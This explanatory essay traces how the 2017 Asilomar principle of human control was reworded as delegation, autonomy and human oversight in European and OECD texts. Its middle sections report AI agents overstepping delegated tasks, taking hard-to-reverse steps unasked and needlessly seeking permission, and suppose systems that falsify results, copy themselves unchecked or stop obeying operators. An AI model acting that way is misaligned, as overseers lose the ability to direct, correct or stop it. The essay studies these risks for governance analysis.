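# From the Asilomar principle of human control to human oversight in OECD and EU texts on AI

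## The principle, the later texts and the terms

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that people should choose which decisions AI systems make and keep the ability to correct or stop those systems. The phrase covers very different arrangements. For example, a judge can set aside a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk, a clerk can reopen a refused loan application, or an engineer can shut down a running model.

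One early and widely signed version of the principle of human control came from a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The participants agreed, as the sixteenth of 23 principles, that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Delegating here means handing a decision to an AI system, whether or not anyone can later take it back. Between 2018 and 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), European Union (EU) lawmakers and two groups of European advisers wrote related ideas into their own texts. By 2024 their usual term was "human oversight", meaning arrangements that let assigned people monitor an AI system in use and override or stop it.

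### The Asilomar conference

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, convened the meeting under the name Beneficial AI 2017, as a sequel to a conference it had held in Puerto Rico two years before. Scientists had met at the same venue, Asilomar, in 1975 to define limits for biotechnology, and the technology news site GeekWire drew this parallel when it reported on the new principles.

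On one panel at the conference, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others discussed what might happen if people succeeded in building human-level AI. Other speakers addressed more immediate issues. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson talked about automation and income, and the law scholar Matt Scherer talked about managing risks to the public.

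*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the organisers arrived at the principles. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and condensed it into draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the event and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and sometimes proposed competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all attendees to measure support for each version. At least 90% of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

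A threshold that high favours wording that people can support for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list but objected to principle 19, which cautions against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Weld thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, and so distracted from job losses. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also signed, but he took the same principle to mean that researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that. The survey measured support for wordings, and people who agreed on a wording could disagree this much about its purpose. The signatories may never have shared a single view of human control that later texts could preserve or lose.

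The organisers hoped the list would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals", and did not present it as a code of conduct. Signing it creates no legal duty. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute whose founders spoke at the event, counted over 1,500 signatures by the end of the month in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The total has since passed 5,700.

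The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come under three headings:

- Research issues (principles 1 to 5) concern the goal and funding of AI research, contact between researchers and policy-makers, and cooperation between teams so that a race does not lead them to cut corners on safety.
- Ethics and values (6 to 18) is the longest group. It runs from safety and the explanation of failures through privacy and the sharing of benefits to a warning against an arms race in autonomous weapons.
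- Longer-term issues (19 to 23) concern AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017, including systems that improve or copy themselves, and superintelligence.

The human control principle, number 16, belongs to the middle group. It sits between a principle on sharing economic prosperity and one stating that those who control highly advanced AI should respect the civic processes on which a society's health depends. The principles that deal most directly with systems escaping human control are in the third group. Number 21 calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and number 22 for strict safety and control measures on self-improving or self-replicating systems.

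A principle's heading is weak evidence of how serious the issue is, since the arms race principle is also in the middle group and few people regard autonomous weapons as a minor matter. Still, an official in Brussels who read principle 16 without principles 21 and 22 would have found a sentence about who makes decisions, with no mention of danger.

### The bodies that wrote the later texts

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is an independent body that advises the President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 9 March 2018 its fifteen members published their *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. They described the Asilomar principles as the product of one of the leading initiatives in the field and proposed nine principles of their own, including one on autonomy that addresses the choice to delegate. The group alone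 is responsible for the statement's contents, which may not be treated as an official position of the Commission.

On the same day, the Commission invited applications for a second body, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which was to draft ethics guidelines "building on today's statement" (European Commission, 2018). Nearly 500 people applied, and the Commission chose 52 from universities, business and civil society (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The group released a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. Human agency and oversight is the first of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

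Neither the draft nor the final guidelines are binding. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) says so, and the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) confirms that the final guidelines created no new legal obligations. Even so, the Commission credits the seven requirements with guiding its later steps towards legislation.

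The OECD is a forum where 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and most EU states, compare and coordinate policy. Its governing council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019, the first standard on AI agreed between governments. The council revised it in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system, and again on 3 May 2024. The second revision replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to carry it out.

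The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, jointly pass EU laws proposed by the Commission. They adopted the AI Act in June 2024. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and companies can face penalties for breaking it. The Act's main design duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in categories that the legislators listed. Article 14 makes human oversight one of these duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

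As of December 2026, the Act's duty to build in human oversight is law, but no company has to meet it yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with staggered starting dates, and two years later Parliament and Council postponed some of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards, late national arrangements for checking compliance, and a heavier burden on companies than expected. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay for high-risk duties at 16 months for the uses listed in one annex of the Act and 12 months for the products covered by another. The new deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

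| Date | Text | Who issued or adopted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Conference participants, convened by the Future of Life Institute | None |
| March 2018 | Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems | European Group on Ethics | None (advice) |
| December 2018 | Draft ethics guidelines | High-Level Expert Group on AI | None (consultation draft) |
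| April 2019 | Final ethics guidelines | High-Level Expert Group on AI | None (voluntary) |
| May 2019 | Recommendation on AI | OECD Council | Political commitment |
| May 2024 | Revised Recommendation on AI | OECD Council | Political commitment |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding law |
| July 2026 | Amendment to the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding law; postpones the high-risk duties |

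The links between these texts vary in strength, but those within Europe are documented. The ethics group cited Asilomar, and the Commission told the expert group to build on the ethics group's work. The expert group took the five ethical principles in its draft from AI4People, an academic project that had compared six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's.

No such trail is visible for the OECD. In its account of the drafting, the OECD credits an informal group of more than fifty experts and names no earlier list of principles. Comparing the OECD's wording with Asilomar's can reveal a difference in meaning, but it cannot establish that the drafters started from principle 16 and changed it.

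### Loss of control and what it is not

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The word "reliably" matters because an off switch that works only as long as the system does not interfere with it gives very little control. The definition does not specify a cause. Loss of control would result if a system worked against its operators, and it might also result if an organisation relied on a system for so long that none of its staff could run things without it.

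People often confuse loss of control with a wrong decision about one person. Programs that advise judges on criminal sentences were already controversial in 2017 for possible racial and gender bias, as GeekWire noted. If such a program overrates the danger a defendant poses and the judge follows it, the defendant suffers a serious wrong. But nobody has lost control, because an appeal court can change the sentence, the vendor can correct the program, and the state can stop using it. This is true even if the program makes ten thousand such errors, as long as someone can halt it.

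The usual remedy for a wrong automated decision about an individual is human review, in which a person re-examines the decision, generally at that individual's request. This would do little against loss of control, because review starts after the decision and depends on an authority that can still change the outcome.

Misuse by a person who is fully in control of a system is another distinct problem. Weld said at the time of the conference that a terrorist who programs an AI system to kill Americans was much more worrying than a system that decides to do so by itself. Weld meant to play down the second danger, but the distinction is sound whichever danger one fears more. A better off switch would not help against the terrorist, who already controls the system and does not want to turn it off.

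EU officials also separate the two risks. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission named the development of chemical or biological weapons as one danger of general-purpose models and "loss of control over the model" as another. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) does the same. According to a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the code's safety chapter commits providers to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, also spoke at Asilomar.

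Some cases fall between misuse and loss of control. If a thief copies a model and runs it, the owner can no longer stop that copy, but the thief can, so this is misuse. If the thief then sets the copy to spread from computer to computer and finds that it no longer responds to commands, the case becomes one of loss of control.

The most awkward case for the Asilomar principle would be a government that handed a decision to an AI system after full debate, then removed every means of taking the decision back so that its successors could not meddle. No crime or malfunction would be involved, and humans would have chosen whether and how to delegate, but nobody could stop the system from then on.

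### The question

Did "human control" keep its meaning as it passed from a conference list into official texts, and what followed if it did not? The imaginary government shows why the wording matters. A rule about choosing might allow that government, while a rule that someone must always be able to override or stop the system would clearly forbid it. In other cases the rule about choosing is stricter. A hospital can satisfy a rule about oversight by having an employee watch over a diagnostic system and be able to switch it off, even if neither the staff nor the patients had any say in whether to use it.

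A move from delegation to oversight could have narrowed the idea of human control by dropping the earlier question of whether to use a system at all. It could also have strengthened the idea by turning an aspiration into something that engineers have to build and inspectors can check. A change of meaning would not prove that officials stopped worrying about systems nobody can stop. That worry may have faded from their texts, or it may have moved from the passages on human control to the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

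## What the Asilomar principle asks: choosing how and whether to delegate

Under the Asilomar principle of human control, it is "humans" who should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and they should delegate in order to achieve "human-chosen objectives". The first part concerns who decides, and the second gives the purpose of delegating. The Asilomar list doesn't define the principle's terms, and the answer to most hard cases depends on which meanings a reader picks.

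### The wording

"Humans" could mean each person whom a decision affects, the system's operator, or humanity acting through its institutions. In the case of a driverless taxi, the company chose to let software drive and the passenger chose to get in, but a pedestrian crossing the road made no such choice. If "humans" means operators, the taxi satisfies the principle. If it means everyone affected, the taxi violates it. If it means humanity, the answer depends on whether some legitimate authority allowed such taxis onto the road.

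Ariel Conn, who interviewed researchers about the principles for the Future of Life Institute, asked the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene whether each person has to make the choice about delegation, or whether a company can make it at the design stage, with buyers accepting it implicitly. Greene answered that the principle "cuts across the choices of consumers and producers" (*Joshua Greene Interview*, 2017). He thought people need not know every decision a machine makes, but should know, as far as possible, what they do not know.

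That answer covers the company and the passenger but not the pedestrian. In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) asked who determines what is good when a technology affects people who never use it. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, refused to sign the list for a related reason. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) wrote that the public would have to trust "technology elites" because the principles did not require developers to disclose the purpose and workings of advanced systems. His objection applies to principle 16 because people cannot choose whether to delegate a decision if they do not know that a machine is making it.

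"How" covers the terms of the handover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists many, including how much autonomy the system gets, how often someone checks on it, and how easily anyone can undo the results. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user called Alice allows an AI agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses at the end of the period, and Alice can revoke it sooner.

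"Whether" adds the option of not delegating at all. A court choosing how to delegate sentencing might decide which program to buy and how much weight to give it. If the court can also choose whether to delegate, it might keep sentencing for judges. European advisers took up this choice in 2018, but refusing to hand a decision to a system does not stop anyone from building the system. Bartosch and colleagues complained that the Asilomar list never considers a ban on "strong" AI, meaning AI with a general ability to learn and develop by itself. The Future of Life Institute itself went further than the list in 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

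The last phrase, "human-chosen objectives", lets a system choose how to pursue a person's goal but not replace it with one it rates more highly. The phrase still allows bad goals, such as a terrorist's, because humans choose those too. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, told the technology news site Gizmodo that AI perfectly aligned with the wrong human values would be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

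### A car's route and a robot's footsteps

Route-finding is the easy case of delegation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also took part in the conference, told Gizmodo that he sat motionless in traffic for an hour after a mudslide while Google Maps kept estimating a 48-minute trip. He eventually ignored the app and took a roundabout way home that saved hours. He had chosen the destination, let the software choose the route, and taken the decision back when the software got it wrong. He could do so because the mistake was obvious and he was holding the steering wheel, but Principle 16 doesn't require that mistakes be obvious or that the person keep direct control.

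In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), Conn asks readers whether they would let a self-driving car choose the destination. The car might detect that its passenger wants to eat and pick the restaurant. Although the car then seems to be choosing the end, a passenger who asks for "somewhere good for dinner" has already chosen an objective, and the restaurant is a means to it. The boundary between ends and means depends on how broadly people state what they want.

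Roman Yampolskiy, the Louisville computer scientist who signed the list, later used a car to separate four kinds of control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Suppose a passenger tells the car to stop:

- Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
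- Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command at all, and stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

"Delegated" is narrower here than in principle 16, where people can delegate a decision and still give orders. The stop at the gym violates the principle if the passenger only wanted to go home. If the passenger had told the car to look after their health, the complaint would be much weaker. An objective as broad as "run the country well" would leave humans almost nothing to choose.

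Greene doubted that anyone could break the rule, because people make AI systems and so have, in some sense, delegated every decision those systems make. He resolved this by reading the principle as a rule about conscious choice. His example was a legged robot, whose controller has accepted that the machine will decide where each foot lands as long as this does not conflict with a higher-level command.

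On this reading, people choose which kinds of decision to delegate, and the principle is violated when a machine makes a kind of decision that nobody meant it to make. The principle therefore rules something out, but it is lenient, because one approval can cover a million footsteps or a million loan refusals by a machine.

For Lin, the conscious choice matters even when the machine performs well. A driver who swerves by reflex into another car has had an accident, but if software makes the same swerve, the injury can look premeditated because someone programmed or trained the software in advance. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin thought the right amount of human control depends on the decision, and he did not ask for it over everything. But he said that without human control, it could be unclear who is responsible.

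### Flexible systems

Footsteps are a narrow kind of decision. Greene worried more about a machine that behaves in open-ended ways, and asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not murder anyone, break the law or spend all the company's money. The manager relies on loose, unstated assumptions that are very important.

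This has become an everyday problem with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had done delegated work, and found 6,623 failures. In 498 of them the agent acted outside the task, and in 276 it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In another 42 it exceeded its authority when passing work to further agents. One user wanted only advice on a document, but the agent started rewriting it.

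These counts of complaints do not measure how often agents overstep, but they do show that Greene's problem occurs in practice with quite ordinary tasks. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. This is a problem for anyone relying on a choice to delegate, because a user who does not notice that an agent has exceeded its task has no reason to withdraw permission.

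One remedy is for the agent to ask the user. OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. But Mittal and colleagues also found 81 complaints about agents that sought permission needlessly. Another remedy is a hard limit like Alice's $50,000, which caps her loss without requiring her to foresee every bad trade. The agent could still make trades within the limit that she would never have approved, or that break the law. Limits seem to address Greene's concern fairly well for money, time and access to files, but much less well for the unstated assumptions he had in mind.

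### Systems that people cannot follow or check

Yampolskiy told Conn that people had "already surrendered control" in many areas. He said AI made over 85% of stock trades in 2017 and also ran power plants and electric grids. He argued that people are too slow to intervene in such processes and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind.

Automated trading complies with principle 16 if "humans" means operators. A trading firm chooses to automate, sets the objective of making money, and can switch its software off. Nobody at the firm can step in before each trade, but nobody approves each of the robot's footsteps either. The important difference from the robot is that a wave of bad trades can hurt savers who never agreed to the automated trading, and the operator's choice does not help them.

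Yampolskiy thought people accept fast machine decisions as long as the decisions match what they would have decided themselves with enough intelligence, data and time. They want to intervene only when the decisions differ, but how to detect this is an unsolved problem. Even a careful choice at the start about how and whether to delegate does not help with that.

In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, pointed out that a superintelligent machine could keep rewriting its own code, and that people might not understand the program to begin with. She did not know how anyone could trust a system vastly smarter than humans, because the usual methods of verification seem to fail. People could still choose whether to delegate to it, but they would have little basis for the choice. Schneider suggested using a human with an artificially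 enhanced brain as a go-between. When Conn asked whether such a person might pose the same problem, Schneider conceded that they might, though she expected a brain that began as human to be easier to trust.

In the *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), Conn asked John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, about aircraft whose automatic systems fly better than some pilots. Havens wanted humans in the loop until systems could show that leaving humans out is usually better. But he thought the most dangerous arrangement is to tell people to sit there because the system works 99% of the time. Even a well-trained supervisor may wait six hours or six weeks before anything goes wrong. Havens still wanted "humans delegating first", together with continued training.

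This warning is mainly an objection to rules that rely on human monitoring. Because Principle 16 does not rely on monitoring, it avoids the objection but also offers no protection once the handover is complete.

### Delegation that nobody decided on

A ministry might let an AI system draft letters, then rank applications, then recommend outcomes. Ten years later, its officials could be signing decisions they can no longer evaluate. Nobody would have approved that result, even though each step was approved.

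*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen to whole societies, without any AI system seeking power, as machines become competitive alternatives to people in work, government and even companionship. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), companies replace human managers because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage, and people then lose the skills they would need to take charge again. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls cases like this "passive" loss of control, and uses "active" for cases where systems work around human oversight.

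The slow build-up is probably the best answer to Greene's question about what a violation would look like. If "humans" means humanity, repeating the ministry's story across a society breaks principle 16, because nobody chose the overall result. If it means operators, there is no violation, because each of them complied. The principle covers this case only if some institution can choose on behalf of everyone, and it doesn't name one.

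*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume people never challenge the systems to which they delegate decisions. The criticism is fair, because people often do object when an arrangement stops working for them, but whether they succeed depends on what they can still undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. The word "whether" in principle 16 would protect people from a slow build-up of delegation only if they could keep reconsidering whether to delegate after the first handover.

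### What the other principles cover

Principle 16 addresses only part of the concern about control. Suppose an AI company, after proper deliberation, lets an AI system run its research toward a goal that its board has chosen. The company has complied with principle 16, but plenty could still go wrong, and other principles on the list cover those problems.

| Principle | What it asks for | A breach at the company |
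|---|---|---|
| 10, value alignment | Highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour reliably match human values | The system falsifies results to look successful |
| 17, non-subversion | Respect for civic processes from those who control highly advanced AI | The board uses the system to manipulate an election |
| 19, capability caution | No strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | Managers drop a safeguard because they are sure no AI could ever get round it |
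| 21, risks | Planning in proportion to the expected impact | Nobody has prepared for a system that stops responding |
| 22, recursive self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves | The system builds its own successor unchecked |

None of the 23 principles plainly requires that people be able to stop any AI system they use. Number 22 comes closest, but it covers only one kind of system. Yampolskiy thought number 10, on value alignment, required this. He said in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017) that talk of value alignment was "just a fancy way of saying" that people should keep control.

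Uuk and colleagues partly agree, holding that a system perfectly aligned with its developers will remain controllable. *Position* (2026) treats alignment and controllability as separate properties, because a model may follow people's preferences in ordinary use and still fail to stop when told to. The two views are compatible if perfect alignment includes stopping on command. But nobody can count on perfect alignment, so it would still be useful to require separately that people can stop the system.

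### How much of loss of control principle 16 covers

Principle 16 covers passive loss of control best, because that kind of loss begins when decisions are handed to AI systems without anyone properly choosing to do so. Even in those cases, the principle works only if "humans" includes more people than the systems' operators.

The Asilomar principle does little about active loss of control. A system that resists its operators is no longer serving human-chosen objectives, so the outcome is contrary to the principle. But the principle provides no way to prevent or end the loss of control, and an operator who chose carefully at the start has already complied.

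A government that irrevocably hands over a decision falls in between. The principle allows this if "humans" means only the officials in office, since they chose it. If later citizens count too, the principle forbids it, because the officials have taken away those citizens' choice of whether to delegate. The second reading fits the principle's purpose better, though the text does not require it. Of the three abilities that people lose when they lose control, principle 16 by itself therefore protects the ability to direct a system, mostly at the moment of handover. It protects the abilities to correct and stop the system only if people can still choose afterwards whether to delegate.

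## How delegation became a matter of personal autonomy, 2018

Principle 16 leaves open which humans choose and whether they can take back a decision they have delegated. In 2018, three European groups took up the idea of choosing whether to delegate, and they answered these questions differently. All three treated the choice as part of autonomy, people's capacity to govern their own lives. By December, the person choosing had become a consumer or user who decides whether to accept an AI system's decisions.

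### "Whether, when and how"

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies put "autonomous" in quotation marks whenever it wrote about machines. It explained in March 2018 that in philosophy, autonomy means the capacity of persons to make laws for themselves and choose their own goals. The group held that only human beings have this capacity, so it considered "autonomous system" something of a misnomer.

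The group based its principle of autonomy on this human freedom, from which it inferred that people need control over machines and knowledge about them. All "autonomous" technologies must therefore respect people's freedom to decide "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions" to them. This wording resembles Asilomar's "how and whether to delegate decisions", but adds "when" and "actions". The first addition lets a surgeon, for example, delegate the stitching but not the first incision, and the second covers robots that do physical work. The group also placed the requirement on the technology, whereas principle 16 covers only what humans should do.

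The group's most important addition, in the next sentence, is that autonomy also involves transparency and predictability, because without them users could not "intervene or terminate" a system when they thought this morally required. Here, unlike in principle 16, the user's choice plainly continues after the handover.

Transparency doesn't guarantee that anyone can step in, though. The group itself mentioned software that trades large quantities of stock in milliseconds. A trader could understand such a program completely and still be too slow to prevent a bad trade.

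The group also connected delegation to human dignity. It wanted people to keep the right to decide which tasks go to a human and which to a machine, and it considered it unethical to manage people like objects or data, even where this is technically possible. A company that let software dismiss employees without any manager taking part would violate this idea of dignity, even if every dismissal were justified and the company kept control of the software and could switch it off at any time.

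In its principle of autonomy, the group spoke of users as the ones who choose, but its principle of democracy added that dignity and autonomy "centrally involve" self-determination by democratic means. Under that principle, a pedestrian who never agreed to driverless taxis has a say through the legislature that allows or forbids them. All the later European wording on autonomy from 2018 gives less of a say to people who don't use a system themselves.

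The group very likely took its phrase from Asilomar, since the two share wording and the group had described the Asilomar list a few pages earlier. But it cited no source for the phrase, and it said that it based its principles on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Meaningful human control

The demand that users be able to intervene probably comes more from a debate among diplomats and campaigners about lethal autonomous weapons, which could select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Their standard was "meaningful human control", which meant that humans must keep enough control to be morally responsible for the outcome. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies cited Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, for this idea. The group also reported that most states in the United Nations talks in Geneva had endorsed banning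 weapons that require no such control.

Meaningful human control can be a stricter standard than principle 16. A commander might choose to let a drone select its own targets for a month to achieve an objective the commander has set. This complies with principle 16 if "humans" means operators. Meaningful human control would probably forbid it, because nobody has enough control over the individual attacks to answer for them. This is uncertain because the group acknowledged that the nature and meaning of such control still needed work.

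A harder case is an officer who approves every strike but has ten seconds for each and no way to check what the screen shows. A human decides every time, but it would be odd to call this control meaningful. The group saw this danger too, asking whether people would be well placed to take responsibility or would serve as moral "crumple zones", inserted into a system just to absorb the liability.

The group applied the standard of meaningful human control to civilian life, arguing that the software in these weapons is not very different from software in everyday use. It saw broad agreement that such control is essential for moral responsibility in driverless vehicles as well. Its wording about intervening and terminating strongly resembles the weapons debate, because users are supposed to intervene when they consider it "morally required", as someone who must answer for the result would. The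 group never said, however, that the wording came from that debate.

In December 2016, a month before the Asilomar conference, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) had already recommended that technical organisations accept meaningful human control of weapons as beneficial to society.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence used the phrase more narrowly in its draft guidelines of December 2018, where it appears in a passage on weapons and concerns the selection and attack of individual targets. The group warned of an uncontrollable arms race but noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. The draft covers human control over civilian systems mainly in a separate requirement on oversight.

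### Decide, delegate, decide again

In November 2018, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) gave a more developed account of delegation. It compared 47 principles from six sources: the Asilomar, IEEE and European ethics group lists, a draft declaration from Montreal, a code proposed by a UK House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society organisations.

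"An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society" found that most of the AI principles it reviewed fitted the four principles of bioethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. It added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system works and hold someone accountable for it.

In medicine, autonomy means that patients decide which treatment they receive. Patients most often lose this power involuntarily, when illness leaves them unable to decide. Floridi and colleagues observed that when people use AI, they willingly give up some of their decision-making power. Respecting autonomy then means balancing the decisions people keep against those they delegate.

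The AI4People paper quoted Asilomar principle 16 in full, which documents the principle's influence on its account. It also quoted the European ethics group's principle of autonomy, but only the part about people's freedom to set their own standards. It left out the part about choosing "whether, when and how" to delegate decisions and actions.

They called their own proposal "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model. It has three steps:

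1. **Decide.** People determine which decisions to make themselves and which to hand over.
2. **Delegate.** They hand over a decision where an overriding reason, such as better results, outweighs the loss of control.
3. **Decide again.** They can override the delegation and take the decision back.

The example is an airline pilot, who switches on the autopilot because it flies well and can switch it off to regain full control of the aeroplane. Floridi and colleagues inferred that human autonomy should be promoted, and that the autonomy of machines should also be restricted and "made intrinsically reversible", in case people need to re-establish their own.

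The third step fixes the main weakness of principle 16. A government that irrevocably hands over a decision violates the decide-to-delegate model, even if it chose carefully.

The autopilot is a favourable example, though, because the pilot is in the cockpit, knows how to fly, and can switch the autopilot off without it interfering. Floridi and colleagues ask only that a delegation remain overridable "in principle", which allows delegations that nobody could override in practice. They recognised one such case when they warned that people who lose their skills in aviation or medical diagnosis could be dangerously vulnerable when an AI system malfunctions. A pilot who has forgotten how to fly can still turn off the autopilot, but cannot then fly the plane safely.

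Floridi and colleagues also argue that a "decision about who should decide" must draw on knowledge of how the AI system would act in a person's place. This is sensible, but it does not answer Susan Schneider's worry that people might be unable to verify a system far smarter than they are. If so, the model proposed by Floridi and colleagues would seem to count against delegating, though they did not draw that conclusion.

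The paper referred to the people who choose simply as "humans", while conceding that they do not all have equal power to choose. Only a small fraction of humanity designs the systems that change everyone else's lives. Collective choice remained in the paper as a separate recommendation that policy-makers create a public process to assess which tasks people should not delegate to AI at all.

Sorting the Asilomar principles under five headings also separated Principle 16 from the warnings about an AI arms race, self-improving systems and the upper limits of AI. Principle 16 went under autonomy, while the warnings went under "do no harm", together with privacy. A reader who later adopted only the section on autonomy would get the choice to delegate without those warnings.

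In their chapter on opportunities and risks, Floridi and colleagues warned that people might delegate important decisions in the wrong way, then lose the ability to monitor the systems and correct errors, while harms accumulate and become entrenched. This is close to what Uuk and colleagues later called passive loss of control. Floridi and colleagues also worried that fear might lead a society to use AI too little.

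### The rights of a consumer

Three weeks later, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its draft. Its link to Asilomar is documented but indirect, through AI4People. The draft adopted AI4People's five principles but did not repeat the decide-to-delegate model.

The experts defined autonomy as freedom from subordination to AI systems or coercion by them. For a consumer or user, they wrote, this includes "a right to decide to be subject to" direct or indirect AI decision making, along with rights to know about direct or indirect interaction with AI systems, to opt out, and to withdraw. Read literally, a right "to decide to be subject" is only a right to say yes. The experts must have meant a right to decide whether to be subject, since a right to opt out would otherwise have little point.

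The larger change is to the verb "delegate," which at Asilomar implied that the decision belonged to humans to begin with. In the draft, someone else has already delegated the decision, and the consumer chooses whether to accept that. For example, when a bank has handed its lending decisions to a program, the applicant decides whether to be judged by it.

The idea of delegation as a matter of personal autonomy is modelled on a patient's consent to treatment. The experts derived autonomy from human dignity, then presented informed consent as the value that puts autonomy into practice.

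If "humans" in Principle 16 means operators, the loan applicant has no say in whether the decision is delegated to an AI system. The draft would let the applicant refuse, and would also let a hospital patient refuse a diagnosis from an AI system.

The right is much less useful if every bank in town uses the same program and none offers an alternative. Elsewhere in the draft, the experts wrote that AI systems should not threaten people's ability to refuse AI services, and that government bodies should systematically offer citizens a way to opt out of automated processing of their data. In a passage on face recognition and similar technologies, they also admitted that on the internet "consumers give consent without consideration".

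People who are neither consumers nor users get little from these rights. The pedestrian has no contract with the taxi company to withdraw from, and savers cannot opt out of a market crash that trading software causes. Even a customer who withdraws ends only their own dealings with the system, which keeps running for everyone else. If an AI company's research system stopped obeying its operators, no consumer right would help, because the system might have no consumers.

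Traces of the broader idea remain in a footnote that gives workers a right to decide "individually and collectively" how AI systems operate in their workplace, and in a requirement on respect for human autonomy, which uses the word "delegate". The experts wrote that people are increasingly willing, and expected, to delegate decisions to search engines, navigation systems and virtual coaches, and that personalised services may manipulate them. They wanted such systems to support users' own preferences and to set limits on how far the systems intervene. The experts discussed systems that improve themselves without supervision in a separate passage on long-term concerns, where they could not agree.

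The decisive phrases compare as follows:

| Text | Decisive words | Who chooses | What they choose | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 16, January 2017 | "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" | "Humans", without a definition | Which decisions to hand over, and on what terms | None named |
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, March 2018 | "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions" | Users, and citizens through democracy | What to hand over and when, and whether to intervene | Machines impair human freedom, or nobody is responsible |
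| Floridi and colleagues, November 2018 | "decide which decisions to take" | Humans in general | Which decisions to keep, hand over and take back | People delegate too much |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, December 2018 | "a right to decide to be subject to" AI decisions | The individual consumer or user | Whether to accept an AI system's decisions | Subordination, coercion and manipulation |

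### What "autonomy" covers

The word "autonomy" makes these texts look more alike than they are. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that policy texts use the word for separate concerns that need different remedies. Prunkl divided autonomy into authenticity and agency. People have authenticity if their beliefs, values and motives are their own and not the result of manipulation. They have agency if they can act on those beliefs and values and have meaningful options.

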